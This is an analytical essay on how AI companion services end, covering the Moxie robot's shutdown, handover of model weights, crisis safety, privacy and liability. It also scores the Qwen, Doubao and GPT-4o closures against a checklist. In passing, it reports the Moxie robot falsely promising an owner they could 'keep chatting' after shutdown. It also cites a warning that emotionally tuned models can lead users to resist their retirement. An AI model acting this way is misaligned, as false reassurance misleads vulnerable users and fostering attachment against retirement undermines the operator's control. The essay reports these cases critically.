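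In December 2024 Embodied told owners of its Moxie robot that its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that it could not find another. In its *Closing FAQs*, it said Moxie would probably stop working "within days", on a date it did not know. There would be no support staff and no refunds, although Embodied would try to give priority to purchases from the past 30 days if someone bought the company. It would delete children's data if it dissolved, but would transfer the data to any buyer. It also noted that its terms allowed it to stop without notice. By comparison, when Amazon ended support for its Astro robot that autumn, it refunded the full $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit.

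Embodied included a letter to help parents explain the news, written as if from the fictional laboratory that Moxie came from. Parents posted videos of crying children. One parent hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye", according to an excerpt from Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review feature in Longreads (2026).

Nobody seems to have prepared the Moxie robot for conversations about its shutdown. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes an owner named Heather asking whether she should keep Moxie on her shelf afterwards. Moxie said it liked the idea because "that way we can keep chatting", a promise the company knew to be false. It then thanked her for their talks and asked for a favourite memory.

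Embodied's chief executive said that owners offered to pay much higher subscriptions or buy the company, and asked for the software. The *Closing FAQs* had ruled out running Moxie without the company's servers. Later that month, Embodied announced that some of its former engineers were building a program to do that, as OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* reports. Embodied was probably describing the robot as it then worked, but a parent could reasonably have taken the answer as final, told their child that Moxie was gone and thrown the robot away.

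The former engineers' program, OpenMoxie, was ready in January 2025. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* letter told families to install a final update before the servers shut down, by 30 January at the latest. There was no official way to restore a robot that missed the update. Because there was no customer support, the letter referred questions to a Reddit thread and a TikTok video. It also disclaimed liability for the company and its current and former staff.

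According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the project, a family needs a computer on the home network, a free program called Docker that runs packaged software, and a paid account with OpenAI. Moxie's daily missions and reading activities work, but several newer activities and the parents' app are missing. Parents can set the schedule, remove activities their child dislikes and write simple conversations.

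OpenMoxie therefore moved the control software into the home but kept using OpenAI's model. Parents now paid for the model instead of the company, and the cost was small. OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute at the time to turn speech into text, so ten minutes of a child's talk a day cost about $1.80 a month, plus the charge for the replies. But OpenAI's terms for the accounts parents used barred customers from sending it personal information about children under 13, and nearly all the children Moxie was made for were under 13. Parents who followed the instructions may have been breaking OpenAI's rules without knowing it.

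### Whom people blamed

*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed Embodied's public messages and owners' online reactions. It found that the company had designed no proper ending, so parents had to do all the emotional, technical and explanatory work. The paper contrasts this with the care companies take over a robot's first days in a home.

In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public instead. They found 11 relevant videos of the shutdown on social media and edited four of them, which showed distressed children, into a four-minute film. They showed it to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering and whether the service should have had to continue.

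Participants most often blamed the company, for its finances and for building a robot that could not work without it. They also said parents, developers, marketers and the government had responsibilities. Democrats tended to stress the company's failure and Republicans the parents' judgment, though the groups were small and one researcher first sorted the answers. Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should continue. Supporters suggested a final update with basic functions, pre-recorded replies, software that owners could run themselves, or a fee of $10 a month. Opponents said a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers. Some thought children were better off without the robot, or that losing it would teach them about loss.

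The film presumably made the loss look worse than it was for a typical family, since calm children seldom appear in viral videos. The participants had not owned a Moxie and were not asked about OpenMoxie. Yang and colleagues themselves judge OpenMoxie harshly, as damage control that came late and without support and required skills that most families lack. This seems fair to the company, which had four years to prepare, but less fair to the engineers, who had lost their jobs and gave some families a working robot when they would otherwise have had none.

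Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* proposes software escrow, an arrangement common in business computing. A trusted outsider holds the source code, the documentation and the tools for running the system, and releases them if the supplier fails. Escrow would have spared Moxie's engineers a rushed rebuild and given schools and clinics software to maintain. But Embodied, Moxie's maker, could put in escrow only what it owned, which did not include OpenAI's model, and an escrow agent does not pay the cost of generating the robot's replies.

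### Which parts could change hands

In Moxie's case, families got the part that was easiest to give. The other parts of a companion differ widely in who could safely receive them.

| Part | Who could receive it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The user who wrote it, or a new host if that user agrees | Characters that belong to other companies or imitate real people |
| Memory | The user it describes | Anyone else who holds it can read it |
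| Software that selects memories | Anyone | Staff time to tidy and document it, and other companies' code |
| Voice | Sometimes the user or a new host | Contracts with an actor or a voice supplier |
| Model weights | Anyone, if the operator owns them or an open licence covers them | Hardware, and the fact that nobody can recall them |
| Safety filters | Anyone can have the software | The staff who act on its warnings do not come with it |

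An unlicensed copy like Nostalrius is hardly possible for a companion. A game's client gives volunteers the art and the maps, and they can observe the rules. A companion app gives them only a chat window, and nobody can recover the model's billions of weights by reading its replies, although users can train another model to imitate those replies. Unless the weights leak, as the code of City of Heroes did, the operator decides whether the original model runs again.

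A company could release an offline edition, since small models run on phones. But replacing the large model with a small one would change the companion, and users already trying to decide whether it is still the same would notice. A memorial app that replays saved messages and recordings without simulating new replies may be kinder.

### The hardware a model needs

Whoever takes over the weights needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. The memory needed in gigabytes is the number of weights in billions, times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits. Hobbyists often compress them to 4 bits, which makes the replies slightly worse.

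| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary gaming computer |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two expensive graphics cards |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 200 GB | A server in a data centre |

A computer running a companion model needs memory for the conversation as well as for the model. A user with a gaming computer can keep a small model running for the price of the electricity, but a user who has a large model, or no computer, needs someone else to run it.

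That could be a group of users. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 users of Wren, the invented companion service, form an association. If each receives 60 replies a day, at the tenth of a cent per reply assumed earlier, the group pays about $30 a day, or $1.80 per person for 30 days. That price assumes a commercial host that already runs the model for many customers. If Wren uses its own model, the association has to rent hardware for it. One card at an assumed $2 an hour costs $1,440 for 30 days regardless of use, or $2.88 each for 500 people. If only 50 are left after a year, each pays $28.80, and the group may have to close the service again.

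### Safety filters and crisis handling

A group that can afford the hardware still has to look after its users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a group of 500 weekly users would average about three such cases every four weeks, and people who join to keep an AI partner running may be at higher risk than the average user. Volunteers would have to find the messages, judge them and respond, possibly at night, while grieving for the same service themselves.

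Safety filters don't automatically carry over to replacement software either. Embodied advertised a safety layer called KidFilter for Moxie. OpenMoxie's component list includes no equivalent, though OpenAI's model has its own safeguards and parents can write the robot's instructions. Parents who change those instructions also become responsible for testing them.

Even companies sometimes fail to make AI toys safe for children. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News got a plush cat for children as young as three to describe massacres and gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw it. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon also removed many AI toys in December 2026 and announced stricter checks on new ones. Nobody can withdraw a program in this way once a few hundred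 families have installed it at home.

### Other people's secrets

The Nostalrius team could reasonably promise to release anonymised player data, because a character's level and equipment reveal little once the name is removed. Removing names does not anonymise chats with a companion, because a user who has described their job, town, divorce and sister's illness is still identifiable. An operator should therefore never pass its store of conversations to volunteers, however trustworthy they are. Users can instead load their own exports into the new service.

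Even then, the people who run the new server can probably read what users send to it. Professional operators have failed to protect such records. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a researcher who could access 13 million conversations held by a companion robot maker. Running the model on the user's own computer avoids this problem, which is the best argument for small models.

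If an operator trained its model on users' conversations, releasing the weights could also expose parts of those conversations, because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. An operator that hopes to publish its model one day has to keep private chats out of the training data from the start.

### Who answers for harm

Embodied's letter made families responsible for installing and maintaining OpenMoxie and for obeying all applicable laws. A dissolving company risks little by setting such terms, and it has little money left to pay anyone who successfully challenges them.

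Volunteers who keep a companion running might take on more legal responsibility than they realise. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies to operators, meaning whoever makes such a service available to users in the state. It requires them to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An association that runs a companion for its members could well count as an operator if some of them are in California.

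The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. But they exempt free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so an injured user of a volunteer project might have nobody to claim from. Courts would have to decide whether a failing company's last release counts as commercial.

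An operator can narrow both gaps by requiring, as a condition of the licence, that a registered organisation with insurance take over the service. This costs money and deters casual volunteers, which is partly the intention.

### What developers promise about retired models

The large developers that supply models to companion services have begun to make promises about old models. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users who value a particular model, research on past models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences.

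This promise means only that the company could bring a model back, not that users will have access to it. Anthropic has done something similar once, by keeping Claude Opus 3 available to paying customers after retiring it in January 2026. The promise ends if the company shuts down, so a small companion company that copied it would protect its users against a change of plan but not against bankruptcy.

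Preservation may also make an ending harder to accept. Some Reddit users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* believed that the company was holding their companion captive, still intact. If a developer still has the weights, users who believe this are partly right. A developer that keeps a retired model should tell users whether it plans to bring the model back. If it has no such plan, it should not mention the archive as a consolation.

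If a company publishes a model's weights, users can keep running it after the company retires it. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced. Anyone could download them, and xAI could not take them back. But the files came to about 500 GB, and running the model required eight graphics cards with more than 40 GB of memory each. Most people would therefore use it through a hosting company that chose to offer it. They would still depend on an operator, but they could switch to another.

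The objection to publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone. Anyone with some skill can then train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot fix faults found later in the copies people have downloaded. An old model adds little danger to the public if people can already download stronger ones. It could still harm its former users, because a model that encouraged dependence or handled crises badly will keep doing so on their computers.

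### When to hand over a companion

Suppose that Wren's model is small, began as an openly licensed one, and had its further training on invented dialogues. Wren could hand it to the association of 500 users with a year's money. Rent for one card comes to $17,280, and a part-time clinician at an assumed $2,000 a month to $24,000. The total of $41,280 is under a quarter of what 30 more days of full service would cost for everyone. It would help one user in 200, so it cannot replace notice, a farewell or an export, but it would be a responsible use of money if the following were true:

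- Wren holds the rights to everything it hands over, or has removed what it does not own.
- The recipient is an organisation with named people in charge, insurance and a budget, and it serves adults only.
- Users join by choice and bring their own records. Wren gives the association no conversations.
- The association tests the companion's replies to people in crisis before opening, and someone qualified is on call.
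- The licence lasts for a fixed period that Wren cannot cut short at will, and the association has agreed in advance how it will close.
- The transfer takes place while Wren's engineers are still employed and its servers still work.

Failing companies find the last condition hardest to meet. Embodied's engineers did the work after losing their jobs, and the last server bill set their deadline. A company could avoid this by putting its software in escrow and enough money for a year's running costs in a separate account while it still has investors.

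Wren does not need to find an association for users who can run a model themselves. It could publish the weights with the hidden instructions and a plain guide, and warn that nobody will be watching for trouble. This is reasonable for a general companion used by adults, but it leaves out everyone without the equipment, as OpenMoxie did, so Wren should not describe it as a solution for all its users.

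Some companions should end with the service. An operator should not hand a children's companion to volunteers, because parents cannot check how strangers moderate it and children cannot judge the moderation themselves. It is safer for a family to run a robot at home with a parent supervising, but the family still needs a model supplier that accepts children's data. Operators also should not pass on personas that imitate living people without their consent, or model weights trained on private chats.

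A handover also makes no sense when the operator closes the service because the companion is dangerous. Whiting and Ockner could not responsibly have given their tarot bot to its most devoted users, because those were the people they were worried about. The founder of Yara AI published only the crisis-switching software and shut down the AI therapist.

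## Judging a closure: Doubao, Qwen and GPT-4o

An operator that decides against a handover can still end a companion well or badly. Between August 2025 and July 2026, three large companies withdrew something that some users treated as a friend or partner. OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, while Alibaba and ByteDance removed user-made characters from their chatbot apps, Qwen and Doubao. All three apps stayed open, and none was mainly a companion service. A checklist with one item for each step of an ending helps compare what the companies did.

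### The checklist

| Item | Done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss estimated | Before the announcement, the operator works out who relies on the companion, and how heavily | It counts users but not how much they rely on it | It gives no sign of either |
| Notice | Users get at least 30 days, with the date, the real reason and whether the ending is final | They get a warning that is shorter or omits one of these | They find out when the companion stops |
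| Payments | The operator stops sales at the announcement and refunds unused time | It does one of the two | It does neither |
| Farewell | Users get time for a last conversation, and the operator prepares the companion for it | They get only the time | The companion stops before they can say goodbye |
| Export | Users can save all chats and settings at once, in a form other services can read | They can save part of this, or all of it with great effort | They can save nothing |
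| Something left running | Users can go on with the same companion, including its memory | They get a substitute that lacks some of it | They get nothing |
| Support | Distressed users get crisis contacts and a person to write to | They get general help pages | They get nothing |
| Deletion | The operator sets a date, deletes the records and confirms it | It promises deletion without a date, or sets a date without a clear promise | It does not mention the records |

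Operators get credit only for what they announced or what users and journalists recorded, so a company that estimated the loss but told nobody is marked "not done". The 30-day notice period comes from Taiwan's rule for online games, because nobody has measured how much notice a companion's users need. An item does not apply if there is nothing for it to cover, as with refunds for a free service.

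In *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reader replied that companies don't need to end a chat humanely and should teach users not to see a person in the interface. Such teaching might help new users, but many of Soulmate's users grieved even though most knew they were talking to software.

### Six days for Qwen, twelve for Doubao

Chinese apps call user-made characters "agents". Doubao users could give an agent an identity, a tone and a set of rules, and each agent kept its own memory, according to *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), a report on ByteDance's notice by the technology site IT之家. Alibaba's dates come from a second IT之家 report, *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026).

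| Date in 2026 | Qwen | Doubao |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 July | Users can no longer create agents | |
| 3 July | | ByteDance announces that agents will stop on 15 July |
| 4 July | Alibaba announces that human-like and user-made agents will stop on 10 July | |
| 10 July | These agents stop, and users lose their settings and chats | |
| 15 July | The remaining agents stop | Agents stop, but users can still read and save their chats |
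| 15 October | | Last day to read or save anything |

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* dates the Doubao and Qwen closures to 15 July, when China's rules on human-like AI services took effect, and describes Qwen's as immediate. But the Qwen agents people were most likely to use as companions had stopped five days earlier, after six days' notice.

Neither company mentioned the rules. ByteDance blamed a "product adjustment" and Alibaba "upgrades and maintenance". But a ByteDance employee called the rules the direct cause in *你的AI对象，要被强制"下线"了* (roughly, "Your AI partner is about to be forced offline", 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer. The employee said that an app with hundreds of millions of users could not review every character they made, that some users had turned even a language-practice agent into a lover,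 and that closing all agents was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. 凤凰网科技's *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体* (2026) relays another explanation for Qwen, that casual chat with minor characters used a lot of computing power and earned almost nothing.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* gives 382 million monthly users for Doubao in May and 167 million for Qwen, but neither company has said how many had a companion. The only count is from 2024, when ByteDance reported over 8 million agents and Doubao had 26 million monthly users. If agents had grown as fast as users, there would have been about 118 million by 2026. The number of companions was probably lower, since later users may have come for other things and many agents were tools.

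The companies also differed in what users could save. Alibaba added an "export conversation" button to each agent's page in its latest app, though users had to copy the agent's settings themselves. The Next Web overlooks this button when it reports that Qwen gave users nothing. ByteDance had no way to export everything and suggested screenshots or shared text instead. One user with more than a year of chats told the Economic Observer that she would have to scroll through tens of thousands of messages and tick each one.

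ByteDance also told users that they could create new agents in Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Reports disagree about what users could transfer. The Economic Observer writes that they could transfer some data but no chat memory, and Sixth Tone says they had three months to migrate characters. The Next Web found that users had to start from scratch, without the character's memory. Sixth Tone adds that the two apps' servers were not connected, so users doubted that a transferred character would be the one they knew.

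### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only subscribers got the model back.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had needed more time to change how they worked and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that it had since improved the personality of newer models and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

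GPT-4o disappeared from ordinary accounts on that date. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that old conversations would continue with newer models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, a paid service that connects other software to OpenAI's models. Business and education customers kept it inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April, 49 days longer than people who paid for their own accounts.

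The 0.1% figure probably understates the share of people with access who still chose GPT-4o. Free users lost access in August, so they lowered the figure if OpenAI counted them. If, for illustration, 5% of users were subscribers, then 2% of subscribers were still choosing it each day. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also doesn't measure how much any of them relied on the model.

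### Protests and rebuilt characters

Chinese users complained to the companies, deleted the apps and asked to pay to keep their characters. Fu reports that a social media campaign urged people to phone the authorities as well as the companies. On 1 August, users protested together on RedNote. One protester, a woman from Tianjin surnamed Tang, had no AI companion but used her agents to develop stories with characters she had invented. She told Sixth Tone that she gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its characters easily slipped out of role.

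Others tried harder to rebuild their companions. A woman surnamed Chen had modelled her Doubao agent on a former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She joined a group that campaigned for users' rights, moved what data she could to Maoxiang, and paid for a new version on another service, but the replacements did not feel the same. The student whose companion was a character from Genshin Impact had saved screenshots of their chats every day. On their last day they went over old memories, and she told him, "No matter what, I will find you again." She then tried several other platforms, but each new version disappointed her.

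爱范儿 reports that users found rebuilt characters had a different voice, reasoned differently and remembered less, but satisfied users had less reason to talk to a reporter. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Ma and Zhang (2026) found opinion on the social network Weibo divided. Some users objected because the agents had long been their companions, while others saw the closures as sensible business or compliance.

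GPT-4o's supporters organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and researchers have studied them more closely than the Chinese users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Loss of choice was another strong theme, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." People who used GPT-4o for work also complained that they had spent months learning its habits and then lost it without notice.

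*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,400 posts by theme. The largest group, at 30%, was about users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Another 11% were about the campaign itself, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. Another theme was how OpenAI had managed the change, including the notice it gave and whether the replacements were ready. So #Keep4o was partly a consumer dispute, and a better farewell would not have satisfied everyone in it.

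The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said they had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning, and an English-speaking user who compared the change to losing a companion. These comments were chosen as clear examples, so they do not show how common such feelings were.

Some users also said that the newer models were cold and had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this with a clinical assessment of several GPT generations and found that empathy had not changed. The users could still be right that they had lost something, because two models can be equally empathetic by a clinician's standards and still differ in phrasing and humour, which is how people recognise a companion.

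### The scores

GPT-4o has two columns because OpenAI handled its two removals so differently.

| Item | Qwen, July 2026 | Doubao, July 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss estimated | Not done | Not done | Not done | Partly |
| Notice | Partly (6 days) | Partly (12 days) | Not done | Partly (15 days) |
| Payments | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not done |
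| Farewell | Partly | Partly | Not done | Partly |
| Export | Partly | Partly | Done | Done |
| Something left running | Not done | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Support | Not done | Not done | Not done | Partly |
| Deletion | Partly | Partly | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The "partly" that Doubao gets for leaving something running is generous. Maoxiang let people go on talking to a character with the same name and description, but it used a different system and the character remembered nothing. One user told the Economic Observer that Maoxiang stopped her after 15 to 20 minutes because her "energy" had run out. She could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan (about $3.70) a month. Tang wanted a cast for her stories, and Maoxiang was a poor tool for that. Chen did not see the character as the same companion at all, so on her view the score should be "not done".

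Qwen and Doubao get the same score for export because Qwen had a good tool and a short deadline, while Doubao had a bad tool and a long one. A Doubao user with 35,000 messages who needed two seconds to scroll to each one and tick it would have had about 19 hours of work, or 11 minutes a day over the 104 days that followed the announcement. Under Qwen's six-day deadline the same work would have taken more than three hours a day, but Qwen had a button for it. Either a good tool or a long deadline can make export tolerable, and the worst combination would be a bad tool with a six-day deadline.

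The farewell scores assume that users saw the notice in time. A user who opened the app once a fortnight had about a 43% chance of opening Qwen during its six days' notice and about an 86% chance of opening Doubao during its twelve. Neither company appears to have prepared the characters for a last conversation.

ChatGPT scores "done" for export because users kept their conversations in their accounts and could already download all their data at once. But a user who continues an old conversation with GPT-4o now gets replies from a different model. For someone attached to GPT-4o, that may be harder to bear than an archive that does not reply.

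The payments score for February is also debatable. OpenAI offered no refund, and a subscriber who had renewed a $20 monthly plan just before the announcement had about $10 of it unused on 13 February. But the rest of ChatGPT still worked, and many subscribers would not have noticed the change.

ByteDance said it would "process" the chat data under its privacy policy and that users would no longer be able to view or recover it in Doubao. Several news reports went further, stating that ByteDance would permanently delete the chats after 15 October. Alibaba promised deletion but gave no date.

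### Closing quickly for safety

A regulator might answer that some of these items should score low, because a slow and gentle closure prolongs the harm. Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance makes the case for China's rules in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview in Legal Affairs Reference. She describes three dangers. Companies can exploit the private thoughts people share with a companion. The companion learns where a user is vulnerable and can keep them talking until they are addicted. And a user who hears only agreement loses the correction other people provide, which can push someone already in distress to extremes.

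If she is right, each extra day of notice adds a day of exposure, and a staged farewell could deepen users' attachment just before the closure. Delay can also make a closure impossible. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, so the attachment is itself a safety problem. The GPT-4o case fits this warning, since users got the model back within a day. But they may have had good reasons to want it back, and OpenAI cited neither safety nor dependence when it finally retired the model.

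Some users' accounts support Xin. Chen told Sixth Tone that talking to her ex-boyfriend's double had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. But the research is mixed. 爱范儿 describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which heavy use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people with few friends offline. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 users in mainland China in which more attached users were less lonely and reported higher well-being. Neither survey can establish cause and effect, because lonely people may seek out companions and contented people may enjoy them more.

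Even if dependence is a serious harm, it does not justify the July closures. The agencies gave companies more than two months to prepare, so they evidently did not regard every existing companion as an emergency. The rules did not require the closures, either. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told the Economic Observer that it had prepared for the rules and planned no major changes. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to another companion app, which makes little sense if the aim was to end their dependence. Alibaba's closure fits the safety argument better because it offered no replacement, but Alibaba did not make that argument either.

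Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, thinks the shutdowns are inevitable for now. But she told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters, and that better regulation of platforms would be preferable to outright bans. She argues that society does not recognise this kind of grief, and that users can recover only when it does. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, worries more about addiction, because a companion that always agrees may make people less able to accept disagreement from anyone else. But he expects AI companions to be regulated, as video games were, rather than completely banned.

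Of Chen Yu's three requests, only moving the character seriously conflicts with Xin's concerns. Saving memories conflicts least, because an operator can stop a companion's replies at once and still leave the chats open for months, as ByteDance did. Mourning requires the companion to stay on only for a short time. But if the relationship was harmful, moving the character intact moves the harm too, possibly to a service with weaker safeguards. Refusing to help has a similar risk, though, since people like Chen will pay someone else to rebuild the character.

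A fast closure is easiest to defend for particular groups. An operator could immediately end children's access to romantic characters, and should immediately shut down a companion that encourages self-harm. It could let other adults continue for a month, perhaps with a daily time limit. Xin calls the balance between users' autonomy and their protection an open question.

The closures of Qwen and Doubao were nearly a natural experiment. Both happened in the same fortnight under the same rules, but one gave users three more months with their chats and the other gave none. A survey of former users of both could have shown whether the extra months helped people to settle or kept them going back, but nobody seems to have done one.

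### What the checklist misses, and where its items conflict

The checklist covers how a company carried out a closure, but not whether the closure was necessary. Alibaba and ByteDance could have kept agents for adults and paid for more review, as MiniMax apparently chose to. A company that closed a harmless companion with a perfect farewell would score well, while one that kept it running under stricter rules would get no score.

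It also gives one score to groups of users that a company treated differently. OpenAI's business customers kept GPT-4o until April and its subscribers until February, while free users never got it back after August. Operators tend to give the longest transition to the customers who pay most, who may not be the most attached. Scoring each group separately would show this.

Some items conflict. Doubao's three months of access helped people save their chats, but meant that ByteDance held intimate conversations for another 92 days. A longer export period always has this drawback, which grows with the number of people who never come back for their data.

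Keeping part of a service running can undermine a clear shutdown notice. After August 2025, GPT-4o's supporters had good reason to think protest could bring the model back, because it already had. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it kept the model available to developers, so it was gone for most users but not for anyone able to use the API. Under the checklist, API access counts in OpenAI's favour, although it may keep some users trying to get their companion back.

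A replacement can also serve the operator more than the user. Maoxiang had fallen from a peak of more than 6 million monthly users to about 3.9 million by June. Doubao's closure sent it people who were already attached to a character and had been chatting for free. Offering them somewhere to go was reasonable, but charging them to continue after 20 minutes should count against the score.

Finally, the checklist omits whether users could compare the old companion with its replacement before the old one stopped. Users can judge much more easily whether a new version is close enough while they can still talk to the old one. ChatGPT's subscribers could make this comparison for about six months, and could return to GPT-4o if they disliked the newer models. Doubao's users had 12 days to try a rebuilt character in Maoxiang while the original could still answer. In August 2025, users of GPT-4o had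 no time to compare.
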